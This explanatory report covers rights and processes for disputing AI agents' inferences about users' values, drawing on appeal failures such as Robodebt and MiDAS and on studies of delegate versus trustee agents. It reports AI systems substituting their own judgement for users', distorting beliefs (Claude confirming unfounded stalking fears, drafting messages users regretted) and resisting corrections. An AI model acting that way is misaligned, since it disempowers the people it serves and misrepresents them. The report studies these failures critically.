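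"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" proposes a new right for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy, damage reputations, or are hard to verify but are used in important decisions. The data controller would have to explain in advance why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the controller's purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge unreasonable inferences.

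The provider would struggle to answer the first of these questions, because the shopping agent relied on receipts from one unusual year. But it could answer the last one quite well, since its method may be right about most shoppers with similar receipts and still be wrong about her. A right to reasonable inferences would therefore protect people more against careless profiling than against the mistakes a reasonable method still makes. To correct her profile, she needs a right that applies to wrong inferences even when they are reasonable.

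*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has weakened companies' objection that explaining their methods would expose trade secrets, by giving courts and regulators a way to examine such claims. Cost is a more serious problem, since an agent may draw thousands of conclusions about one person. Limiting the right to high-risk inferences would reduce the cost, but it would probably exclude the shopper's taste in shirts while covering the beliefs behind her vote. The proposal could also backfire, because requiring providers to prove that their inferences are reliable gives them a reason to collect more data about users.

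Two rulings have closed part of the gap since 2019. *SCHUFA* lets people contest certain scores directly, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* entitles them to an explanation they can use to do so. Both apply only to significant automated decisions, and neither sets a standard for how good an inference must be.

### Rights as of December 2026

For everyday purchases, the shopper can already use most of the rights to know and correct, but rights to human review mostly apply to bigger decisions.

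| Law and status | Know | Correct | Undo | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR (in force, amendments pending) | Copy of stored inferences; explanation of significant automated decisions | Inaccurate or incomplete data; objection in some cases | Notice to recipients of the data; compensation for harm from a breach | Human intervention in significant automated decisions; regulator or court |
| EU: AI Act, Article 86 (apparently in force, high-risk rules from December 2027) | Explanation of certain high-risk decisions | None | None | None under this article |
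| UK: GDPR as amended in 2025 (in force) | As in the EU, after a reasonable search | As in the EU | As in the EU | Provider's complaints process; human intervention in significant automated decisions; regulator or court |
| California (access and correction in force, automated-decision rules binding from January 2027) | Stored inferences; from 2027, the logic of significant decisions | Inaccurate information, which must stay corrected | None for a purchase | From 2027, an opt-out or human appeal for significant decisions |
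| Colorado (older privacy law in force, new law due in January 2027) | Personal data; from 2027, the technology's role in adverse decisions | Inaccurate data; the new law's right excludes opinions, predictions and scores | From 2027, reconsideration of a covered decision | From 2027, human review where commercially reasonable |

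## Where have appeal systems failed, and why?

In several of the worst failures of automated decision-making, people had a right to appeal and many who appealed won, but the systems kept making the same mistake for years. Official inquiries and audits in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan show how this happened.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, now known as Robodebt, to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The system took someone's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$1,500 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her income averages A$750 a fortnight over the year. She truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the system would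 calculate that she had failed to report A$750 every fortnight. The shopping agent made a similar mistake by treating a year when money was tight as typical.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reports on an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies. The first problem was the early letters, which were unclear and left out the phone number of the team in charge. Many people who complained hadn't realised that the system would average their income unless they entered it fortnight by fortnight. Officials had also stopped asking employers for missing records, so recipients had to find payslips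 that could be several years old. Leaving that work to recipients let the department plan 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, compared with about 20,000 a year when staff did them.

Glenn nevertheless accepted that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had, and mainly recommended ways to make the system clearer and easier to use. In April 2019, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) welcomed "significant progress" on those recommendations. Seven months later, the government stopped relying on averaging alone. The Ombudsman had helped improve the letters, but the debts in them still had no legal basis.

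The Administrative Appeals Tribunal did find the fault in Robodebt's use of income averaging. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 tribunal decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it. People who challenged averaging won the point about four times out of five. But there was only about one such ruling for every 800 people with an unlawful debt, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level. The department didn't appeal against the rulings or apply them to anyone else. In 2018, an official advised against challenging one because that would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

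The tribunal was independent and gave people a proper hearing, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. A provider could handle complaints about value profiles the same way, correcting the shopper's profile promptly and courteously but leaving the same faulty inference in thousands of others.

Compensation has taken even longer. A class action ended in 2021 with a A$112 million settlement, on top of refunds. A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, then uncovered thousands of documents about what officials had known. In June 2026, the court replaced the settlement with one that adds up to A$475 million in compensation, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The administrators expect to pay the last individual claims by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. Some of that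 money will go to people who became mentally ill after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a clear route to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, publication of the rules behind such decisions, and normally no debt collection while someone disputes the debt. Australia has since replaced the tribunal. Kyrou, who was its president, writes that the new one must publish decisions with major legal or policy implications, must report systemic problems to ministers, and can order an agency to attend a hearing. He is confident that these changes would have exposed Robodebt by 2017, but concedes that the department could still have found a way to avoid a ruling.

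### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly ordered thousands of parents to repay childcare benefits. Its algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of risk, according to Pi, Lichner and colleagues' *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). An early estimate put the number of people wrongly accused of fraud at up to 26,000.

Parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal could appeal to independent courts, but for years the courts upheld the tax authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, which was ruining them. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't document €200 of her own contribution might have to repay the full €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this reading until October 2019. Parents also struggled to find out what they had supposedly done wrong, because the authority gave them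 incomplete files. The Dutch parliament's inquiry report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), criticised the courts as well as the tax authority and the politicians.

In a 2017 report on 232 families, the national ombudsman called their treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation. But an ombudsman can't order an agency to act, and most parents waited years for help. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and compensation is still unfinished.

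An independent reviewer is little help if they have to apply a rule that is wrong. Suppose a provider's policy is that a value profile is correct if it fits the user's purchases. If a shopper disputed that she puts price first, an outside reviewer applying that policy would look at her receipts and confirm that she does.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. It flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, and a state review of some of them found that 93% were wrong, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.

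Staff involvement didn't solve the problem. The agency separately reviewed cases that the computer had identified and staff had also worked on. By May 2017 it had overturned 47.5% of those checked, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaging was again a major cause, as the agency had averaged people's quarterly wages in 72% of the cases it reversed. The lower error rate doesn't show how much the staff helped, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But a provider can't assume that a decision is sound just because an employee has looked at it.

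Many people lost their chance to appeal because they didn't hear about the accusation in time. The state auditor found that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, as Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reported. The auditor also wanted the agency to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

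The agency eventually reviewed more than 62,000 fraud penalties that people hadn't appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%, and began refunding $20.8 million (WKAR, *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*, 2017). The lack of an appeal was therefore a poor sign that someone agreed with the penalty. This is the best evidence in any of these cases against judging a system by its number of complaints, and it makes the low use of Habermolt's revision page harder to interpret as satisfaction.

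Michigan stopped making fully automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, but the refunds came two years later. Bridge Michigan reports a further payout in 2022.

The table shows what went wrong at each step.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 433,000 people | Up to 26,000 people in an early estimate | 53,633 cases flagged |
| Known error rate | No overall figure | No overall figure | 93% of the automatic cases reviewed |
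| Notice | Unclear letters without the right phone number | Demands for repayment | Too poor for many people to appeal in time |
| Reasons | Little explanation of averaging | Incomplete files | Accusations poorly explained |
| Hearing | Available, but people needed old payslips | Available, but small errors could cost everything | Lost if the deadline had passed |
| Independent review | Found the fault, but the department ignored it | Courts upheld the strict rule until 2019 | Overturned most findings that people appealed |
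| Remedy | Payments expected to end in 2028 | Unfinished since 2021 | Refunds from 2017, further payout in 2022 |

### Forty-three disputes about AI

Pi and colleagues looked for patterns across a wider range of disputes. They found 87 candidates in a database of AI incidents, two earlier academic collections and news reports. They kept cases where identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when new ones revealed nothing new. This left 43, including disputes about exam grades, police face recognition, chatbots and data centres.

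People directly affected by a system took part in 26 of the 43 cases, but they acted without a campaign group, professional body or regulator in only two. In one, a passenger won compensation after Air Canada's chatbot misled him. In the other, a McDonald's customer sued over the alleged recording of voiceprints at a drive-through, and the case was dismissed. Someone with a complaint about one shirt would probably have to act alone.

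The organisations resisted in six ways:

- They denied responsibility. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that only employers made hiring decisions.
- They denied or played down the harm. An executive at an American eating-disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot.
- They tried to restrict who could complain, or where. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to it because it was based in New York.
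- They defended the algorithm as more objective than people, or blamed its human operators.
- They kept evidence secret. Idaho called its formula for disabled people's care budgets a trade secret.
- They made small concessions or delayed. Arkansas adjusted home-care hours for individual plaintiffs while resisting changes to the system that had cut them.

A personal agent's provider could similarly argue that the agent only followed the user's instructions, that she approved the purchase, or that she can always edit her profile. Each of these may be true in a particular case, so an outside reviewer would need to see the agent's log.

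Idaho's case shows how long resistance can last. People who received care sued in 2012. When the state refused to reveal its formula, they argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to challenge the cuts, and in 2017 they won a settlement that required a new system and better appeals. In March 2025, a court found the state in contempt for still not complying and appointed an official to supervise it. Pi and colleagues conclude that enforcing a decision is a separate stage that needs its own monitoring. Corrections to a value profile also need monitoring to ensure that they are carried out.

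Organisations abandoned the system or practice in 16 of the 43 cases, while people received compensation or had something restored to them in only 7. Sixteen disputes were still going on in 2026. These figures aren't success rates, because unreported disputes are missing and one of the earlier collections was about algorithms that organisations had given up, which makes abandonment look more common than it is. Some people also wanted a system stopped, not money. The coding is sometimes inconsistent too. For example, a dispute about unpaid wages at McDonald's is listed as resolved within a year in one place and as ongoing in another.

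Disputes ended quickly when the harm was obvious, one organisation was clearly responsible and it had an easy alternative. In 2020, for example, the British government withdrew an algorithm that had lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades, and used teachers' assessments instead. An AI agent's provider can also easily correct a profile that misrepresents a user's values. But the harm is often small and hard to see, and the company that built the agent may blame the one that trained the model.

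### Appeals on social media

Social media companies handle far more appeals than courts do, usually about posts they have removed or accounts they have suspended. *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) describes an online experiment that tested whether different forms of appeal changed how fair, accountable and trustworthy people found an automated moderation decision, and how much control they felt they had. None of the designs did better than offering no appeal.

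The participants' written appeals suggest why. People disputed the decision itself, but they also questioned whether the company should moderate such content, whether it should use automation, and why it applied its rules inconsistently. A form that can only restore one post doesn't address those broader complaints.

*Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) reports a study in which explanations and the chance to appeal both made people rate a decision process as fairer. The decisions concerned loans and illegal holiday rentals, where people may more naturally expect an appeal. In interviews, Yurrita Semperena also found that people's ability to contest a decision depended on help from officials and others around them.

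Both experiments measured opinions, so a provider should also measure how often appeals change the result, and whether the changes last.

Since 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has let users of online platforms take a rejected moderation complaint to a dispute body of their choice that a national regulator has certified as independent. This costs users little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if they win. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in complex cases, but the platform doesn't have to follow its decision.

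The European Commission reported that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, which shows that the platforms' own complaint systems had missed many mistakes. The figure doesn't mean that half of all moderation decisions are wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to take them this far.

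Access to evidence has also been a problem. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest dispute bodies, can decide in the user's favour by default if the platform doesn't send it the disputed content, so that a company can't block a review by not replying. A similar rule would suit personal agents. If the provider can't produce the record behind a purchase, the reviewer should accept the user's account of it.

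The Act does little to help the shopper because it covers platforms' decisions about content and accounts, not an agent's private notes about its user.

### Who could review a dispute about a value profile?

Suppose the shopper corrects her profile to put the treatment of workers first when she buys clothes. The provider confirms the change, but her agent buys Shirt A again. The ratings below are judgements based on the cases above and the earlier tests of agents.

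| Reviewer | Independence | Cost | Speed | Access to private data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent | None | Almost nothing | Seconds | Already has her notes, so nobody new sees them |
| Another company's model | Independent of the provider, but may share the first model's defaults | Cents | Minutes | Sees what she sends, so a second company holds it |
| Provider's staff | Weak, because the provider pays them | Moderate | Days | Can see logs that she can't |
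| Outside ombudsman or dispute body | Strong, if its income doesn't depend on who wins | Moderate to high | Weeks or months | Needs the provider to cooperate |
| Regulator or court | Strongest | Free for her at most regulators, high in court | Months or years | Can order disclosure, but a court case may become public |

Asking the same agent is worth trying, because it may have overlooked the new entry. But it might misread the entry again, and its explanation might persuade her to accept the mistake.

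A second model can easily check facts. It could compare the log with the corrected profile and report whether the agent used the new entry, gave it enough weight and had a better shirt available. It is less suited to judging whether the profile describes her correctly, because the models that Balepur and colleagues tested couldn't predict what users would reject.

Provider staff with access to the log could find a technical fault that nobody else can see, such as an old note that keeps reappearing. But their employer has a reason to prefer explanations that cost it less money.

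An outside dispute body would be the best reviewer when the provider rejects a correction or fails to make it work. She could send it the disputed entry, her correction and the record of the purchase, and hold back the rest of her year of chats unless the reviewer explained why they mattered. The body would need a legal right to the provider's logs. After Robodebt, the Royal Commission recommended that departments have a duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* lists the Ombudsman, the privacy regulator and the tribunal among the checks that had failed to hinder the scheme.

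How reviewers are chosen and paid can also bias their rulings. If the provider chooses and pays the reviewer, the reviewer may hesitate to rule against it. The EU's model has the opposite risk, because users choose the reviewer, and one that often sides with users will attract more cases. Funding reviewers through a fixed levy on providers and assigning cases at random would avoid both problems.

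Outside review needn't cost each user much. If one user in 100 has a dispute each year that the provider's staff can't settle, and each review costs $100, the cost spread over all users is $1 per user per year. The review body could limit the number of reviews by turning away minor one-off complaints and combining small ones about the same fault into a single case.

Regulators and courts are too slow to help someone return a purchase within a 30-day window. They are mainly useful for making a provider comply, or for changing a practice that affects many users.

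### Power over a person and speaking for one

Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch tax authority had power over people who couldn't choose a different system. Under Robodebt, for example, Australian officials could take money from people's tax refunds and future benefits. The user of a personal agent, by contrast, can overrule or replace it.

The disputes also differ in whose interests are at stake. A benefits agency has to protect public money, so a reviewer must consider its interests as well as the claimant's. The provider has no comparable interest in recording that the shopper puts price first.

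Several lessons still apply. A provider that finds a faulty inference in one profile should search for it in others, including those of users who never complained, as Michigan eventually did. It should publish the kinds of error that reviewers find, without identifying anyone, so that it can't hide them as the Australian department did. While a user disputes an entry, the agent should stop acting on it and ask her instead. The provider should also have to provide the receipts and chats behind an inference, because it holds them and the user may not.

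Reviewers also need the freedom to question the provider's rules. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations from a workshop on government AI, recommends letting people present relevant facts that the automated process left out. It also proposes testing a system's appeal process on realistic cases before launch. A provider could run a similar test by planting errors in volunteers' profiles and measuring how many people get them removed and how long it takes.

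Notice may be even more important when an agent speaks for someone. People with a Robodebt usually found out eventually, because a letter arrived or money disappeared. If the shopper's agent tells her housing cooperative that she favours the cheapest cleaning firm, she loses no money and nobody sends her a letter. Her neighbours know what the agent said, but they have no reason to think it was wrong. The cooperative could send each member a copy of any opinion or vote an agent submits in her name. The copy should go directly to her, not through the agent, while she can still change it.

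## Should the person's own word always decide?

An outside reviewer who takes up the shopper's complaint will find conflicting evidence about what she values. She says that the treatment of workers comes first, but a year of receipts suggests that price does. Most correction channels accept what she says. That is usually right, but people don't reliably describe their own values, and some researchers want agents to look beyond what their users say.

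### The case for the user

First-person authority is the presumption that people are right about their own minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives the example of someone who says "I believe that it's raining" and hears the reply "no, you don't", which would ordinarily be a strange mistake. But few philosophers today think that people are always right about themselves. The entry also describes Kate, who trusts her therapist and so believes the therapist's false claim that she distrusts her mother. An AI's fluent description of a user could mislead the user in the same way.

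One defence of the presumption is that people shape their attitudes as well as observing them. If someone asks the shopper whether workers' pay matters more than a low price, she can make up her mind by thinking about pay and prices, without searching her memory for evidence about herself. The philosopher Richard Moran bases self-knowledge on people's responsibility for their own attitudes. Victoria McGeer compares a person who knows her own mind to a driver, who knows where the car is heading because she is steering it. The agent, with its year of receipts, is like a passenger, who may also see where the car is heading but only by watching the road. McGeer adds that describing yourself commits you to living up to the description. Moran's argument is weaker for attitudes that don't respond to reasons, such as some desires.

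Speaking for someone wrongly is also harmful in itself. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used privacy-preserving software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in one group of about 50, people had sent partners, exes or relatives messages that Claude drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues hold that each person has to discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its judgement for theirs can disempower them even if it means well.

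Nobody is clearly better placed than the user to judge her values. The language models that Balepur and colleagues tested were unreliable judges, as were patients' relatives, and a provider may profit from one answer. So the best case for the user's word only requires her to be a better judge than the alternatives, even if she is sometimes wrong, and she is the one who has to live with the result.

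### The case against

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson presented studies in which people misidentified the causes of their own choices. In one, people said they preferred a product for its quality, although all the products were identical and its position seems to have determined their choice. Wilson later accepted that their argument doesn't apply to causes people are conscious of. So the shopper may be wrong about why she bought last year's shirts but still right about what she values.

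Choice blindness is harder to dismiss. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* describes the standard experiment, in which people choose the more attractive of two faces and then explain their choice. Sometimes the researchers secretly swap the faces before asking for the explanation. In most of those trials, people didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. They were no less certain or specific than when they explained their real choices.

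Few people have deep convictions about strangers' faces, but political views can shift too. In *Depolarizing American voters*, false feedback about people's survey answers made them see themselves, at least briefly, as more open to competing candidates. A user who reads a wrong profile may also come to agree with it, which could be why some of Yun's participants preferred the AI's portrait to their own.

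Approval in the moment can also mislead. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as potentially disempowering.

Receipts have a similar problem, because choosing something changes how much people like it. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites studies in which people came to like options more after picking them and less after rejecting them. In an experiment described in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, even a random choice had this effect, but only if people believed that they, rather than a computer, had made it. If the shopper tapped to approve each cheap shirt, some of her apparent taste for cheap shirts could come from having approved them.

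A person can oppose giving the user the final say and still accept that she is the best judge of her own values. The agent is supposed to represent what the user would endorse on reflection, and her latest statement might express a passing mood or a view she picked up from the agent itself.

### Words or past choices?

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which others infer from their choices. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* points out that economists have often dismissed stated preferences altogether, because what people say often doesn't predict what they do.

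*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared written instructions with example choices as ways of instructing an agent. In the study, 267 Americans chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's 13 choices and another received the instructions. The researchers then compared each copy's choices on 13 new pairs with the person's own. Participants' bonuses could depend on the agents' choices, so they had a reason to write carefully.

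The agent given past choices matched 74% of people's new decisions, and the agent given written instructions matched 71%. An agent given no information about the person matched 65%. The gap between past choices and instructions is less than half a question out of 13, though it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Two past choices worked as well as the instructions, provided they weren't on questions that nearly everyone would answer the same way.

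The main difficulty was writing the instructions. When Claude wrote them after seeing a person's 13 choices, the match rose to 73%, though Claude's instructions were also more than six times as long. The agent that learned from choices did better for 46% of people, the agent that followed their written instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People were bad at guessing which agent would do better for them. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% handed their decisions to the better agent, which is not significantly better than chance.

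This doesn't mean the shopper's agent should trust her receipts over what she says. The experiment judged both agents by what people chose next, not by what those people would endorse. A taste for risk is also very different from a concern for factory workers. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that people's true preferences may be unclear when their words and choices differ, for example because they say what sounds respectable.

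The experiment does show that models already choose between the two kinds of evidence. When the agent had both and they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49%. A user who switches models may therefore get an agent that gives her written instructions less weight, although nobody has told her.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued about a similar choice, whether a representative should act as a delegate, voting as constituents would, or as a trustee, voting for what the representative judges best for them. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them. James Madison warned that enlightened statesmen would not always be in charge.

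Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, gave language models both jobs. They had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters, and four models then voted for each of them on contested policies and on five topics where experts largely agree. As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it scored how well a "yes" and a "no" would serve that voter, and chose the higher total. In the simpler of two versions, the total was

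*U* = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the short term counts.

Suppose the shopper's agent votes this way on her housing cooperative's cleaning contract. It gives the cheaper firm 70 for the short term and 40 for the long term, and the better-paying firm 50 and 60. With α as the weight on the short-term score, the totals are 40 + 30α and 60 − 10α, so the agent picks the cheaper firm whenever α is above 0.5. The model produces the scores and the provider sets α, so the shopper's opinion counts only if it happens to affect the scores.

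On contested policies, trustees that favoured the long term voted more in line with the model's own opinions. GPT-4o's votes agreed with its default view 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee, and agreement rose by 11 to 15 percentage points for the other three models. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The change was largest for invented Republicans, whose votes matched the model's default 19% of the time under a delegate and almost 62% under a trustee. For Democrats, the figure fell slightly, from 92% to 86%.

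On the topics with expert agreement, trustees usually moved towards the experts. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. This shift could reflect better judgement or a drift towards the models' defaults, which already agreed with the experts on all of these topics. To tell which, researchers would need questions on which the experts and the model disagree. They would also need real voters, because invented ones can't say whether the trustee served them well.

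A trustee seems to overrule people most often when their views differ most from the model's, and those people have the most reason to correct it. Fulay and colleagues say that users should at least know when an agent is acting as a trustee. The shopper could reasonably choose a trustee for some tasks, such as stopping her from buying things late at night, but she should get a delegate for her vote unless she asks for something else.

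### When the user has no answer yet

A person's words and choices can both fail to show what they want when they haven't formed a definite preference. Someone who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on a hiking boot, can't say what depth they want. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that agents should help people construct such preferences instead of just asking for them.

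Researchers asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as neckline and material. Participants could answer at once, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone needed help with at least one feature. Participants then stated a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and in 75% after asking for an explanation. The researchers counted any written answer as a preference, so some of these may have been guesses.

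They also tested five models on 300 simulated shoppers based on real records of clothes, films and books. Each shopper had a target item but at first knew only a few of the features that set it apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it was given the full list of preferences at the start. When it had to work them out in a conversation of up to five turns, the shopper chose the target only 27.6% of the time. No model exceeded 56% in any category. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but they didn't volunteer technical explanations.

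When the simulated shoppers had complete descriptions and knew all their own preferences, their choices matched the target more often than the agent's first recommendations did. This supports giving the user the final say, as long as the agent informs her first. But the simulation assumes that each shopper has one right answer from the start and only has to discover it. A real person might form different preferences depending on which examples the agent showed her.

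The shopper may be in this position. She cares how workers are treated but may never have considered whether wages matter more to her than safety. Her agent could show her one shirt from a factory with higher pay and another from a safer factory, and explain what each shirt's label certifies. It should also record which examples she saw, in case they turn out to be one-sided.

### Three things a correction can mean

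When the shopper rejects the note "puts low price first", she may mean that it was never true or that she has changed, the two answers that *Habermolt* suggests offering users. She may also admit that it is still true and wish that it weren't. Each calls for something different:

| | "You recorded me wrongly" | "I have changed" | "I want to become different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old entry | Mark as never true | Add an end date | Keep as a description of her present habits |
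| New entry | Workers come first, with no start date | Workers come first, from October | A goal, with how much help she wants |
| Past purchases | Check all 45 | Check those made since October | Leave alone |
| Next shirt | Buy Shirt B | Buy Shirt B | Show her both, with the labour records first |
| Statements in her name | Correct them | Leave the old ones as a record, and update any still in use | Don't present the goal as something she has achieved |

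The agent can buy the next shirt without knowing which of the first two she means. It needs to ask only when the answer affects something already done, such as a purchase she can still return or an opinion that still counts in a group's decision.

A wish to become different is the easiest to mishandle. If the agent treats the wish as a description of the shopper, it may spend more than she is ready to, or tell her neighbours that she refuses to buy from low-paying firms when she bought from one last week. If it treats her habits as the truth about her, it will keep making the wish harder to fulfil. Yun and colleagues warn that people may limit their own growth by accepting an AI's summary of them as final, and recommend presenting current patterns as starting points for change. The shopper could set terms, such as spending up to $10 more on a shirt from a better factory. If she then buys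 a cheap one anyway, the agent should keep the goal.

### What the user can't settle alone

Suppose the shopper tells her agent, "I care about workers, and Shirt A's maker treats them well." She is the authority on what she cares about, but not on how the maker treats its workers. The agent should record her concern as she states it, save her claim about the maker as a belief rather than a fact, and check it against other sources.

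The distinction matters more when the stakes are higher. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, Claude relied on technical glitches and coincidences to confirm users' beliefs that people were stalking them or spying on them. A user who says she is afraid of her neighbour knows her own fear best, but she can be wrong about whether the neighbour is following her.

The profile also describes other people. Users complain to AI companions about coworkers and relatives, and Yun and colleagues point out that this creates "shadow profiles" of people who never agreed to it. If the shopper tells her agent that her brother is careless with money, the agent can remember that she doesn't want to lend him any, but it shouldn't repeat the accusation as a fact about him.

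Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would limit the user's authority further. They propose that everyone affected negotiate standards suited to an AI system's social role, and that the system follow these instead of a single user's preferences. For the cooperative, such a standard might forbid an agent to vote twice, even if its user says that loyalty to a friend's cleaning firm comes before everything else. The agent should then refuse the second vote but leave "loyalty to friends comes first" in her profile. If it softened the entry to make her more agreeable, it would be misrepresenting her to control what she does.

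### Recording the reasons

If the agent knew why something mattered to its user, it might less often have to choose between what she says and what her receipts show. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value", structured records of what people value and how their values connect. A ranking of preferences can show that someone put career before relationships, but not whether they did so out of ambition or under social pressure. Plain text can record reasons, but it can also record slogans, or suggestions from the AI that the user merely went along with.

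One method has a language model interview people about what they pay attention to when they make a difficult choice. It keeps the criteria that matter for their own sake and drops those that are only a means to something else. In one test, people considered how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl thinking about an abortion. Some who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended with criteria such as whether she could consult mentors with more life experience. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value didn't win.

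An interview like this might have prevented the shopping agent's original mistake. If the agent had asked its user why low prices mattered, she would have said that they got her through a bad year, which makes them a means to an end. A reason such as "people who work for me should be able to live on their pay" would also help the agent with the cleaning contract, which a rule about clothes doesn't cover. But that reason would make it harder to explain why she puts price first for printer paper, since paper mills have workers too. She is entitled to that exception whether or not she can explain it.

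Choice blindness experiments are the most serious challenge to this proposal because they show how readily people invent reasons for their choices. A profile built on reasons might give a fluent rationalisation more authority than the choice it explains. Supporters of revealed preferences can add that Ellis and Huang's agents predicted people slightly better from their choices alone than from their own written accounts.

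Someone also has to decide what counts as a value. A method that always drops low price because it is only a means would misrepresent a person for whom thrift is a way of life. Edelman and colleagues want their models to distinguish changes that people would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. This is sensible, but an agent that made that judgement by itself would be acting as a trustee again. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. The 89% is the share of people who found one process fair, and it doesn't measure whether an agent would act well on the results. For now, a provider could add an optional line for reasons to each entry. The agent could use the reasons to handle new situations, but not to overrule the entry.

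### Questioning a correction

An agent can question a correction without refusing it if it applies the correction first. After putting workers first, the shopping agent might say, "I've made that change. The last three times I showed you both kinds of shirt, you chose the cheaper one. Should I still buy the better-made one if it costs $20 more?" She learns about a pattern in her choices, and the agent learns how to apply her value without asking her to prove that she holds it.

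Asking her a question amounts to refusing her correction if the agent keeps buying Shirt A until she answers, or asks again every week. If an action would be hard to undo, the agent should delay it and keep the correction. For example, if her old and new entries would lead to different votes, the agent could wait to cast the vote and ask her before the deadline.

How the agent asks also matters. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) notes that personal AI will be able to change people's views on almost anything. It contrasts digital rhetoric, which exploits momentary desires to keep people engaged, with philosophy, which seeks wisdom. A provider that earns more from cheap shirts has a reason to prefer rhetoric, so the agent should stick to evidence the user can check, such as three dated purchases.

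The agent should also leave the user's wording alone. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026) reports that teenagers who used language models for college application essays produced less personally meaningful stories than those who wrote alone. They still thought the AI's essays were better, and they lost confidence in their abilities. If an agent offers to polish "I don't want people treated badly for my shirts", the user may accept a more impressive sentence that she doesn't quite mean.

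A provider could test whether its questions help by asking them after a randomly chosen half of corrections and contacting everyone a month later. If most of the people who withdrew a correction after being questioned were still glad they had, the questions helped them think, but if many wanted the correction back, the agent had talked them out of it.
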